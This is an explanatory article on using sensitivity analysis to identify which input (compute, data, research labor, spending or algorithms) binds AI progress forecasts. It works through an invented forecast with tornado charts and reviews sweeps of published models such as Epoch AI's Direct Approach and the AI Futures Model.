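# Finding the binding input in AI progress forecasts through sensitivity analysis

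## What does it mean for an input to AI progress to be binding?

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress use the computation, data, research labor and money that go into building AI systems to estimate how capable those systems will be at some future date, or when they will pass a milestone such as doing all of a company's programming. These inputs rarely matter equally at a given moment. The binding input, or bottleneck, is the one whose increase would raise output, while an increase in any other alone would raise it little or not at all. For example, if a laboratory has more researchers than its computers can keep busy, another researcher adds little, while another thousand processors may add a lot. Forecasters look for the binding input mainly through sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption in a model and recording how far the forecast moves. Which input is binding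 affects the dates they give for powerful AI systems. Much of the argument over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development without more hardware also depends on it.

### The inputs and how forecasts combine them

Compute is the amount of computing work available, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. It depends on processors, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and electricity. A lab splits its compute among training, which produces a model, experiments, which test ideas, and inference, which runs finished models, including the ones that now write much of the lab's code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%.

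Data is the material a model learns from: text, images, worked examples by human experts and, increasingly, exercises in which the model's attempts are scored. Researchers choose and interpret experiments. Money pays for all of these inputs, but only for as many chips as factories have made.

Algorithms are an unusual input, because research produces them and training then uses them. Forecasters measure them by software efficiency, the capability that a unit of compute yields, and call growth in this efficiency "algorithmic progress". Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The name is a little misleading. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the gain probably came from better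 training data, which the usual measurements cannot separate from better algorithms.

Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is software efficiency relative to some reference date. A lab that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, using software three times as efficient as the reference, has 3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, which is the compute it would have needed to get the same result with the reference software. The yearly growth factors of T and A multiply too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year and, after including algorithmic gains, arrives at a deliberately cautious tenfold a year for effective compute.

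Forecasters have used this quantity for some years. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute. In Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), research spending drives progress in both hardware and software. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a lab's whole coding staff, then projects when labs will reach that amount. The AI Futures Project expects that limits on chip production, investment, recruiting or energy may slow the growth of inputs. The model does not represent data separately and implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Varying the model's assumptions therefore could not identify data as the bottleneck, even if it were.

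(Some economists use "effective compute" differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) it means the amount of AI research labor that a stock of chips can supply. That concerns running models. The sense above concerns training them.)

### From farm soil to linear programming

The idea of a limiting factor comes from farming. Van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (1999), trace it to the German agronomist Carl Sprengel. Sprengel wrote in 1828 that a plant needing twelve substances will not grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if any is in short supply. He was trying to explain why salt, then a fashionable fertilizer, helped some fields and not others, and concluded that the unresponsive soil either held enough salt already or lacked something else. The chemist Justus von Liebig restated the rule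 in 1855, and it is usually called Liebig's law of the minimum. One part of Liebig's version holds that adding minerals to a soil already rich in them will not raise the yield.

The salt case applies directly to AI labs. If a lab doubles its research staff and sees no gain, it has learned that researchers do not currently limit its progress, but this doesn't show that researchers are unimportant.

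The economist Wassily Leontief gave economics a formula of the same kind, production in fixed proportions. If each unit of output needs a₁ units of one input and a₂ of another, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in stock, output is

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂)

Suppose an AI accelerator needs one processor and eight stacks of memory. A maker with 1,000 processors and 6,000 stacks can build 750 accelerators. Memory is the binding input, and 250 processors are slack, meaning that they exceed what the binding input allows the maker to use. Eight more stacks would allow one more accelerator, but more processors would add none. Once the maker has 8,000 stacks, processors become binding, and further memory adds nothing until more processors arrive.

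Linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, assigns each limit a shadow price. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines this as the change in the best achievable result when the limit loosens by one unit. The software company AIMMS (2018) gives the example of a factory that makes two kinds of potato chips, with 345 minutes available for slicing, 480 for frying and 330 for packing. The most profitable plan earns $190 and uses only 315 minutes of slicing, so slicing time has a shadow price of zero. An extra minute of frying would add $0.17 to profit, and an extra minute of packing would add $0.33.

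Two limits bind at once in this factory because it can change its mix of products to suit the time it has. An AI lab can similarly shift toward research that uses less of whatever is scarce, so it may have more than one bottleneck.

AIMMS also cautions that the prices hold only for small changes, made one at a time. In its example, extra packing time adds profit at the same rate up to 480 minutes, where profit reaches $240 and the factory makes only plain chips. Beyond that point, frying alone limits profit, so more packing time adds nothing. A manager who doubled packing time to 660 minutes and trusted the original price would expect $110 of extra profit and get $50.

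The computer architect Gene Amdahl arrived at a limit of a softer kind in 1967, when considering how much parallel processors could speed up a program. If a fraction p of the running time gets s times faster, the whole job gets faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a job can be sped up (p = 0.9), making that part ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and making it infinitely fast makes the job only ten times faster. Each improvement helps less than the one before because the untouched tenth takes up a growing share of the time. Amdahl's law fits research well. If writing code takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, an AI that writes code instantly can at most double the pace.

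### Three production functions

A production function is a formula for calculating the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs. The choice of function largely determines how much a shortage of one input can limit output. Let x₁ be research labor, x₂ experiment compute, and Y research output.

The minimum, which is Leontief's function with units chosen so that one of each makes one of output:

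Y = min(x₁, x₂)

Cobb-Douglas, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

Y = x₁^α · x₂^(1−α)

Constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (α·x₁^ρ + (1−α)·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In the CES function, ρ controls how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, and when σ is above 1, they are good substitutes. The other two functions are limiting cases of CES. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and CES becomes the minimum. As ρ approaches 0, σ goes to 1 and CES becomes Cobb-Douglas.

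If two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, doubling only x₁ raises output from 1 to 1/(½·½ + ½·1) ≈ 1.33 under CES with ρ = −1, and to √2 ≈ 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas. Under the minimum, output stays at 1 because the other input has not changed.

| Function | σ | One input ×2 | One input ×10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CES, ρ = −4 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
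| CES, ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | none |

The row for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law with p = ½. Two sequential steps that each take half the total time behave exactly like two inputs with σ = 0.5.

Only the first row has a strict bottleneck, where more of the other input adds no output. In the CES rows, the fixed input binds more tightly as the other grows. A good measure of how tightly an input binds is the elasticity of output to that input, which is the percentage change in output from a 1% increase in the input with the others unchanged. For the CES function with ρ = −1 and equal weights, the elasticity to x₁ is 0.5 when the two inputs are equal, 0.33 once x₁ has doubled, and 0.09 once x₁ has grown tenfold. By then, the elasticity to x₂ has risen to 0.91. Most people would call x₂ the bottleneck at that point, but there is no threshold at which it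 became one.

Cobb-Douglas never produces a bottleneck in this sense, because its elasticities are constant. Suppose a lab has 100 units of labor and one unit of compute, again with equal weights. One percent more of either raises output by half a percent. But a second unit of compute raises output from 10 to 14.1, while a 101st unit of labor raises it from 10 to 10.05. So whether compute is the constraint in this lab depends on whether we compare percentage increases or unit increases. Shadow prices measure the gain from one more unit, so they need to be compared with what a unit costs.

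Testing a model with small changes to its inputs can also fail to show whether one input will become binding. When the two inputs are equal, CES with ρ = −1 and Cobb-Douglas both have an elasticity of 0.5, so a one percent change in one input has almost the same effect in both. They differ noticeably only under large changes, which are the ones that matter for forecasts about automated research. If one input grows while the other stays fixed, output can at most double under this CES function but has no ceiling under Cobb-Douglas.

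CES has become the usual way to frame the argument. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* lists Epoch AI, Davidson and the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu among those who have framed compute bottlenecks this way. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the mathematics of Davidson's forecast, which has three CES functions at its core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. σ has proved hard to measure for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's attempt inconclusive.

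Elasticities are easier to estimate, at least in principle. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending if a lab buys the cheapest combination of inputs for a given amount of research and doubling every input doubles research effort. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By this method, one percent more research labor would yield about a third of a percent more research effort. But the method assumes the lab can buy as much as it likes at the market price, so it is least reliable when the supply of an input is limited, which is the case that matters most in a search for bottlenecks. If a lab wants more chips than its suppliers will sell, its shadow price for chips is above the market price, and the chips' share of its spending understates how much they matter.

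The same choice of function applies to effective compute. The formula A × T lets better software make up for missing hardware without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T, in which software improvements count only up to the amount of compute available to exploit them. Doubling A always doubles capability under the first formula, but does nothing under the second once A exceeds T. They offer the second formula as an illustration, not an estimate. Still, a forecaster who adopts the first has already assumed that compute cannot bind tightly.

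### Inputs that stand in for each other

Many people in the field doubt that AI progress has separate bottlenecks, because they think labs can make up for a shortage of one input by spending more on the others, so progress continues. If data runs short, a lab can use compute to produce synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If compute runs short, researchers can look for algorithms that need less of it. If researchers run short of algorithmic ideas, a lab can pay for a larger training run.

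There is good evidence for the substitutions. Ho describes DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of BERT's training compute. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that labs with vast amounts of AI labor would shift toward research that relies less on experiments, though their model leaves this out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a long compute shortage might push researchers toward algorithms that make better use of small training runs, which labs have had little reason to look for while their compute kept growing.

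But each of these substitutes has drawbacks. DistilBERT needed BERT to exist first, so distillation saves far more for a lab that is copying a capability than for the first lab to reach it. Synthetic data takes compute to generate and check, so using it to relieve a data shortage increases the demand for compute. The bottleneck moves to whichever input replaces the scarce one. Substitution also takes time. A lab cannot change next month's training run by redirecting its research today, though it may redesign nearly everything over five years. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore lower over months than over years, and a claim that an input is binding means little unless it specifies a time period.

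So the objection succeeds against the strict minimum, which assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions and that any surplus is worthless. But bottlenecks vanish only if σ is at least 1 between every input and the rest over the period in question, and labs' ability to make *some* substitutions does not establish that. An input with a σ of 0.5 can be partly replaced, but it still caps progress at twice the present rate if it alone stops growing.

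### Scarce, useful and uncertain

People who call something "the bottleneck on AI" may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Some people call an input binding when it is physically scarce: buyers want more of it than suppliers can deliver, and new supply takes years. Evidence for this comes from order books, prices and construction times. Others mean that adding one unit, or one percent, of the input would raise output more than adding the same amount of any other input. Supporting this claim about shadow prices or elasticities takes experiments, spending data or a trusted production function. Forecasters often mean that their uncertainty about the input moves the forecast more than their uncertainty about any other assumption, which they test by varying each assumption in the model over a range of values.

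Adding more of a scarce input does not necessarily speed up progress. Exceptional researchers are scarce, and no lab can hire as many as it would like. But if every experiment at a lab already waits weeks for chips, hiring another researcher mostly adds experiments to the queue.

An input can also be more uncertain than another without being more useful. In the product formula, A × T, one percent more software efficiency raises effective compute by the same amount as one percent more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ho's best guess for software is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. If a forecaster extends these ranges one year ahead, moving compute growth from 4 to 5, with software at 10, takes the growth of effective compute from 40-fold to 50-fold.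 Moving software growth from 2 to 50, with compute at 4.5, takes it from 9-fold to 225-fold. Software has a much larger effect in this sweep because its range is wider, but the two inputs are equally useful in the model, and compute is the one that takes factories and power stations to expand.

On a logarithmic scale, the swing an input causes in the forecast is roughly the elasticity of the output to that input multiplied by the width of the range the forecaster gives it. An input with a large elasticity can therefore cause a smaller swing than one with a small elasticity if its range is much narrower. For example, if a lab has already signed contracts for all of next year's chips, compute may be the input it would most like to have more of and still barely affect a forecast for that year, because the amount is already known. An input with zero elasticity causes no swing, however wide its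 range, unless the range reaches the point where the input starts to bind.

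## How does a one-at-a-time sweep rank the inputs to a forecast?

Forecasters usually measure these swings with a one-at-a-time sweep. They change one assumption, record how far the forecast moves, restore the assumption and go on to the next. Engineers, health economists and cost estimators do the same with their own models. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on valuing investments that a manager can delay, expand or abandon. It found that the papers relied heavily on one-at-a-time changes, which it calls the simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis.

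### An invented forecast

Suppose an AI milestone needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the milestone needs a million times as much as the best system has now. In this invented forecast, growth in spending adds 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper hardware adds 0.15 and better algorithms add 0.45. As yearly multiples, these are about 2.5-fold, 1.4-fold and 2.8-fold. The multiples multiply, so the orders of magnitude add, and the total is 1.00 a year, or tenfold:

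years to milestone = requirement / (spending + hardware + algorithms) = 6 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.45) = 6.0

These four values are the baseline, the forecaster's best guess for each assumption. The US Government Accountability Office's *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis* describes what to do next. The analyst lists the assumptions to test, moves one of them between two set amounts, records the result, repeats this for each of the others, and then compares the results.

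The forecaster therefore has to choose a low and a high value for each assumption. Suppose investors might lose patience or invest more heavily, so spending growth could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Hardware prices have followed a steadier trend, so hardware gets a range of 0.1 to 0.2. Algorithms get 0.3 to 0.6. Nobody has built a system that reaches the milestone, so the requirement could be as low as 4 or as high as 9.

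With spending growth at 0.1 and everything else at baseline, the milestone takes 6 / 0.70 = 8.6 years. With spending growth at 0.6, it takes 6 / 1.20 = 5.0 years. The forecaster then puts spending back to 0.40 before touching hardware, because otherwise the next result would mix the effects of two changes. The full sweep takes eight runs of the model, plus one for the baseline:

| Assumption | Low | High | Years at low | Years at high | Swing in years |
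|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 4 | 9 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Spending | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Hardware | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

(The swings come from unrounded figures.)

### The tornado chart

Analysts usually draw these results as a tornado chart, which has one horizontal bar for each assumption. The bar runs from the lowest forecast to the highest that the assumption produced. According to Analytica's *Tornado charts*, from the manual of a modeling program, standard practice is to put the widest bar at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape and its name. A vertical line marks the baseline forecast. The invented forecast looks like this:

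```
years          4         5         6         7         8         9
requirement    ████████████████████|██████████████████████████████
spending                 ██████████|██████████████████████████
algorithms                 ████████|██████████
hardware                        ███|███
```

Most of the bars extend further to the right than to the left. The formula divides by the growth rate, so losing some growth delays the milestone by more than gaining the same amount brings it forward. For example, the range for algorithms is 0.15 in each direction, but its bar runs 1.1 years later and only 0.8 years earlier. For spending, the asymmetry also comes from its range, which goes further below the baseline than above it.

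A tornado chart uses only two values of each assumption, so it cannot show what happens between them. Kozlova and Yeomans describe the spider diagram, which draws a line for each assumption through several values. As spending growth rises in equal steps from 50% below its baseline to 50% above, the forecast falls from 7.5 years to 6.7, 6.0, 5.5 and 5.0. Each step brings the date forward by less than the one before. However, a spider diagram has to move every assumption by the same percentages, and assumptions are rarely all uncertain by the same percentages. In this example, a 50% shift takes hardware beyond its range on both sides but does not take spending down to its low value of 0.1. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both, the tornado to summarize many variables and the spider to show a few in more detail.

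### Range swing and local elasticity

The length of each bar in the tornado chart is one assumption's range swing, which is the difference between the forecasts at that assumption's low and high values.

Local elasticity ignores the range and gives the percentage change in the forecast for a 1% rise in one assumption from its baseline. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, call it the relative sensitivity index and define it as

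elasticity = (∂Y/∂X) × (X₀/Y₀)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the baseline values of the assumption and the output. Scaling the slope this way lets analysts compare assumptions measured in different units. Qian and Mahdi point out that it takes no account of how widely each assumption might vary.

In the invented forecast, the elasticity of each source of growth is its share of total growth, with a minus sign because faster growth means fewer years. The elasticity of the requirement is 1, because the time taken is proportional to the distance. A forecaster can also get close to these figures without calculus, by moving every assumption 10% down and 10% up:

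| Assumption | Local elasticity | Swing for ±10% | Swing over its own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 1.00 | 1.20 | 5.0 |
| Algorithms | −0.45 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Spending | −0.40 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| Hardware | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

Algorithms now rank ahead of spending by about three weeks, whereas spending led by 1.7 years in the sweep over the full ranges. The two sweeps use the same formula and baseline and differ only in the size of the changes to the inputs.

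A forecaster could also move each source of growth by the same absolute amount. Changing spending, hardware or algorithms by 0.1 in each direction gives the same range of forecasts, from 5.5 to 6.7 years. They tie because the formula adds them together. So the most important source of growth is spending, algorithms or none of them, depending on how the forecaster sets up the sweep.

The ranking also depends on how the forecaster divides up the assumptions. Spending and cheaper hardware both add compute. If the forecaster combines them into one assumption, "growth in compute", its baseline is 0.55 and its swing for a 10% change is 0.66 years, which moves it ahead of algorithms.

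### Choosing the ranges

Guidance on how far to vary each input differs between fields. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) leaves the low and high values to managerial judgment. The York Health Economics Consortium's glossary entry *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016) recommends plausible extremes, preferably based on published evidence and otherwise checked by a clinical expert. GAO's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* is the strictest, requiring documented sources for the variation. It says that varying an input by a subjective plus or minus percentage is "not useful" and not a valid sensitivity analysis.

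GAO's rule suits its purpose, which is to find what could make a program cost more than planned. If hardware growth is almost certain to stay within 10% of its baseline but spending growth could fall by three quarters, moving both by 10% hides the main risk. The 10% sweep is still a reasonable way to measure local elasticity, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of risk.

Local elasticity is more relevant than swing for finding the binding input, because it measures the effect of a small increase in an input. If the forecaster narrowed the range for spending growth to between 0.3 and 0.5, its swing would fall from 3.6 years to 1.2, behind algorithms, but an extra dollar would have the same effect as before.

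Qian and Mahdi warn that rankings from local methods, such as local elasticity, are typically valid only close to the baseline. If the baseline for spending growth were 0.50 instead of 0.40, the elasticities would be −0.45 for spending and −0.41 for algorithms, so spending would rank first. Equal percentage changes also aren't equally easy to achieve. Over six years, raising spending growth by 10% means spending 1.7 times as much in the final year as the baseline plan, while raising algorithmic growth by 10% means software 1.9 times as efficient as the baseline assumes. The sweep doesn't show which would be easier to achieve.

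When forecasters want to compare uncertainties, each input's range should have the same chance of containing the true value. Analytica suggests running each assumption from its 10th to its 90th percentile, which makes that chance 80%. If a forecaster gives spending a range this wide but gives algorithms only a "most likely" range, the bar for algorithms will be too short.

### Why the longest bar is not an input

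The requirement has the longest bar in both sweeps, but it is a guess about how far away the milestone is, not an input to AI progress, such as chips or researchers, which a lab can increase.

The requirement would rank first in any equal-percentage sweep of a forecast like this one. The time taken is the distance divided by the speed, so a 1% longer distance always takes 1% more time. The elasticities of the three sources of growth add up to the same size, so each one is smaller. Narrowing the requirement would narrow the forecast most, so it is the input to study for a better date. Finding the bottleneck is better done by leaving the requirement out of the ranking and comparing the remaining inputs.

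A long bar for spending would not show that money is the binding input. Adding up the sources of growth is the same as multiplying compute by software efficiency, which assumes that there is no strict bottleneck.

### What the method is good for

A one-at-a-time sweep of a model with ten assumptions takes only 21 runs, two for each assumption and one for the baseline. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea (2008) point out in *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal* that running every combination of low and high values for ten assumptions would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. They were writing about models of radioactive waste repositories, for which a single run can take several hours. At three hours a run, the sweep would take less than three days and the full set of combinations more than four months.

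The results are also easy to interpret, because any difference must come from the one assumption that changed. This makes a sweep a good way to catch mistakes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues note in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that a strong response to a supposedly irrelevant assumption may reveal a conceptual or coding error. If faster hardware growth made the milestone come later in the invented forecast, the forecaster would know to look for a misplaced sign.

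A sweep can also identify assumptions that the forecaster can safely fix at one value and stop refining. Hardware moves the invented forecast by about 0.3 years in either direction, so a month of work on the hardware estimate would achieve little. The same month could achieve much more on the spending estimate. Fixing an assumption is safe only if its bar stays short when the other assumptions move away from their baselines, since an interaction (an effect that depends on the values of other assumptions) could lengthen it.

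A forecaster can check the ranking with relatively few runs by repeating the sweep from several starting points. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) improved a method of this kind that Max Morris proposed in 1991. The method typically uses 10 to 50 starting points spread across the ranges and changes one assumption at a time from each. With ten starting points, the four assumptions in the invented forecast would need 50 runs. The improved version averages the sizes of the effects and ignores their direction. Otherwise, an assumption that brings the date forward in some cases and delays it in others could average out to nearly zero, and the forecaster might wrongly hold it constant.

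A tornado chart does not show the full range of the forecast because it changes only one assumption at a time, a limit that GAO's *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis* also notes. The longest bar in the invented forecast runs from 4 to 9 years, but the milestone would take 2.9 years if every assumption had its most favorable value at once, and 18 years if every one had its least favorable value.

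A sweep can also show how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating* calls an assumption sensitive if changing it by 10% to 50% would make a different option the best one, and very sensitive if a change of less than 10% would. Suppose a government needs five years to prepare for the milestone, and would start an emergency program if it expected to have less. The six-year baseline leaves a year to spare. That margin disappears if the requirement is 17% below the baseline, at 5, if algorithmic growth is 44% higher, at 0.65, or if spending growth is 50% higher, at 0.60. Hardware growth would have to more than double, to 0.35. The figure for algorithms lies outside the forecaster's range, so only the requirement or spending could plausibly use up the margin on its own.

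## What have sweeps of published AI forecasts found?

### Forecasts built on compute

Forecasts in the early 2020s mostly compared the compute that a lab could afford with the compute it would need to train a very capable system. In May 2023 the research institute Epoch AI released a forecast of this kind, the Direct Approach. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people used it widely. The model projects how much a lab will spend on its largest training run, how much compute a dollar will buy and how efficient algorithms will be. The product of these three is effective compute. In the model, transformative AI arrives in the first year that effective compute exceeds a requirement. Because all of these quantities, including the requirement, are uncertain, the forecast uses a Monte Carlo simulation,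 which draws each one at random from a range, repeats the calculation many times and counts how many repetitions reach the requirement by each year.

To estimate the requirement, Epoch AI used scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how closely a model will imitate human text. The better the imitation, the more text a judge must read to tell the model from a human expert. Epoch AI treated AI as transformative once a judge would need about as much text as a scientific paper contains, and gave that length a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (pieces of words). Its middle guess was that a human judge is 53 times slower than a perfect one, with 10 and 290 both plausible. It called this number perhaps the most subjective in the model.

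Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute left the requirement alone and changed other inputs. In 2022 the institute had run a four-month tournament in which 169 people forecast questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts. Some of the questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, so Hadshar could replace Epoch AI's defaults with the tournament's answers:

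| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60M (2023) | $35M (2024) | $60M (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The superforecasters' ranges for the two growth rates do not overlap with Epoch AI's, even though the tournament's 90% intervals should be wider than Epoch AI's 80% intervals.

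Hadshar also changed the inputs one at a time. Growth in spending moved the date most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Their similar effects fit the size of the disagreements between Epoch AI and the superforecasters. At the middle of each range, and after the model scales algorithmic progress down by about a third, the two forecasts differed by a little under 0.2 orders of magnitude a year on each rate. The experts expected the same $60 million training run as Epoch AI, so their growth rates for spending and algorithmic progress caused the whole 16-year delay.

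The tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters who expected slow growth in spending thought that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that the end of "easy money" would make companies such as Meta and Google cut back, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. Some suspected that researchers had recently been spending to show off.

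The spending forecasts were too low. Epoch AI put the cost of 2023's largest training run at $61 million. The superforecasters predicted $35 million for 2024, which would not reach $61 million until 2030 if it grew 11% a year. Spending on large runs had grown by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022, before the tournament, so both groups were forecasting a sharp slowdown. The four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues cite also rules out spending growth of only 11%, because a dollar would have to buy about four times as much compute every year. Epoch AI describes a 30% yearly improvement in hardware as quick.

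In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. It had based the earlier range on only the largest training runs, and it based the new one on all the significant runs in its data. So the spending record supports a rate of roughly 60% or roughly 200% a year, depending on which runs the analyst counts. The model's later defaults give a median of 2029, but Epoch AI had also changed its estimates of algorithmic progress and the requirement, so the change in spending growth alone did not bring the date forward by seven years.

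A larger disagreement lay outside the inputs that Hadshar changed. When the institute asked the superforecasters for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%, while the Direct Approach gave 53% using their own inputs. The experts' median answer was 16%, and the Direct Approach gave 65% using theirs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. This may be a stricter test than Epoch AI's, but it is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The forecasters probably also doubted the compute requirement, or doubted that enough effective compute would produce transformative AI.

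Hadshar repeated the exercise on Cotra's biological anchors, which estimate the compute requirement from quantities such as the computing power of the human brain or all the computation that evolution has performed. Cotra's best guess was a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050. With the superforecasters' answers for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, the model gave 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Hadshar noted that Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 already contradicted some of these answers, even though the superforecasters gave them two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date. Cotra, by contrast, moved a median forecast of 2050 up to 2040 in August 2022.

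### The AI Futures Model

Later forecasts let AI do some of the research. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over more research tasks as effective compute grows, which makes effective compute grow faster. Epoch AI built a website for the model and described it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI called its own ranking of the parameters "superficial" and put more weight on a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples. It also ran the simulation with a more aggressive range for one assumption, the compute needed to automate every task in the economy. Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than Davidson assumed, and updating the model for this brings the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that also covers feedback from the wider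 economy, gives 2034 with its median parameters.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The calculation starts with time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then extrapolate METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that time horizon.

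Next, they simulate how quickly effective compute will grow, using a path of training compute that they supply. Software efficiency rises with research effort, which combines coding labor, experiment compute, and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). Coding labor and experiment compute can partly replace each other. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding, which adds labor and speeds up software progress further.

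In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in this model and finds that one of them could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, which the project calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much effective compute each doubling of time horizon needs compared with the doubling before. At 1, every doubling needs the same amount, so time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. Below 1, each doubling needs less than the last, so time horizon grows faster than exponentially.

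A small difference in this factor matters because it compounds. Suppose that today's time horizon is one hour and that the next doubling takes one unit of progress. Reaching a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. Reaching 125 working years takes 18. (Those two lengths are close to the guesses that different members of the project have made for the Automated Coder.)

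| Growth factor | Progress needed for 1 working year | Progress needed for 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 units | 18 units |
| 0.9 | 6.9 units | 8.5 units |

If each doubling of task length takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the total time can never exceed 10 times that of the first doubling, however long the task. The forecaster's guess about what an Automated Coder must be able to do therefore matters much less than it does with a factor of 1, where it can add years to the forecast.

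The members of the project prefer a factor below 1 because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of every length, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. It is less clear whether that should already affect the next few doublings. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, tried a purely exponential trend with every other setting unchanged and got 2034 instead of 2029. A reader who set the factor to 1 on the project's website got 2042, and Kwa's 2049 also came from an exponential trend. The three results differ because the other settings differed. Kokotajlo also found that if time horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently, even the exponential trend would give 2030.

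A critic of the project's earlier model, from April 2025, had found the same problem from the other direction. Among the simulations in which time horizon grew faster than exponentially, the forecast hardly changed whether today's time horizon was set to 15 milliseconds or four hours. A tornado chart of those simulations would show almost no bar for AI's current ability. That is a good reason to question the model, because evidence about what AI can do now should affect the forecast date.

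In the project's ranking of parameters for the time until the Automated Coder, the next two are the present doubling time and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Both also concern how to read METR's trend. For the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, the most important parameter is how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The slowdown from having ten times less experiment compute ranks lower.

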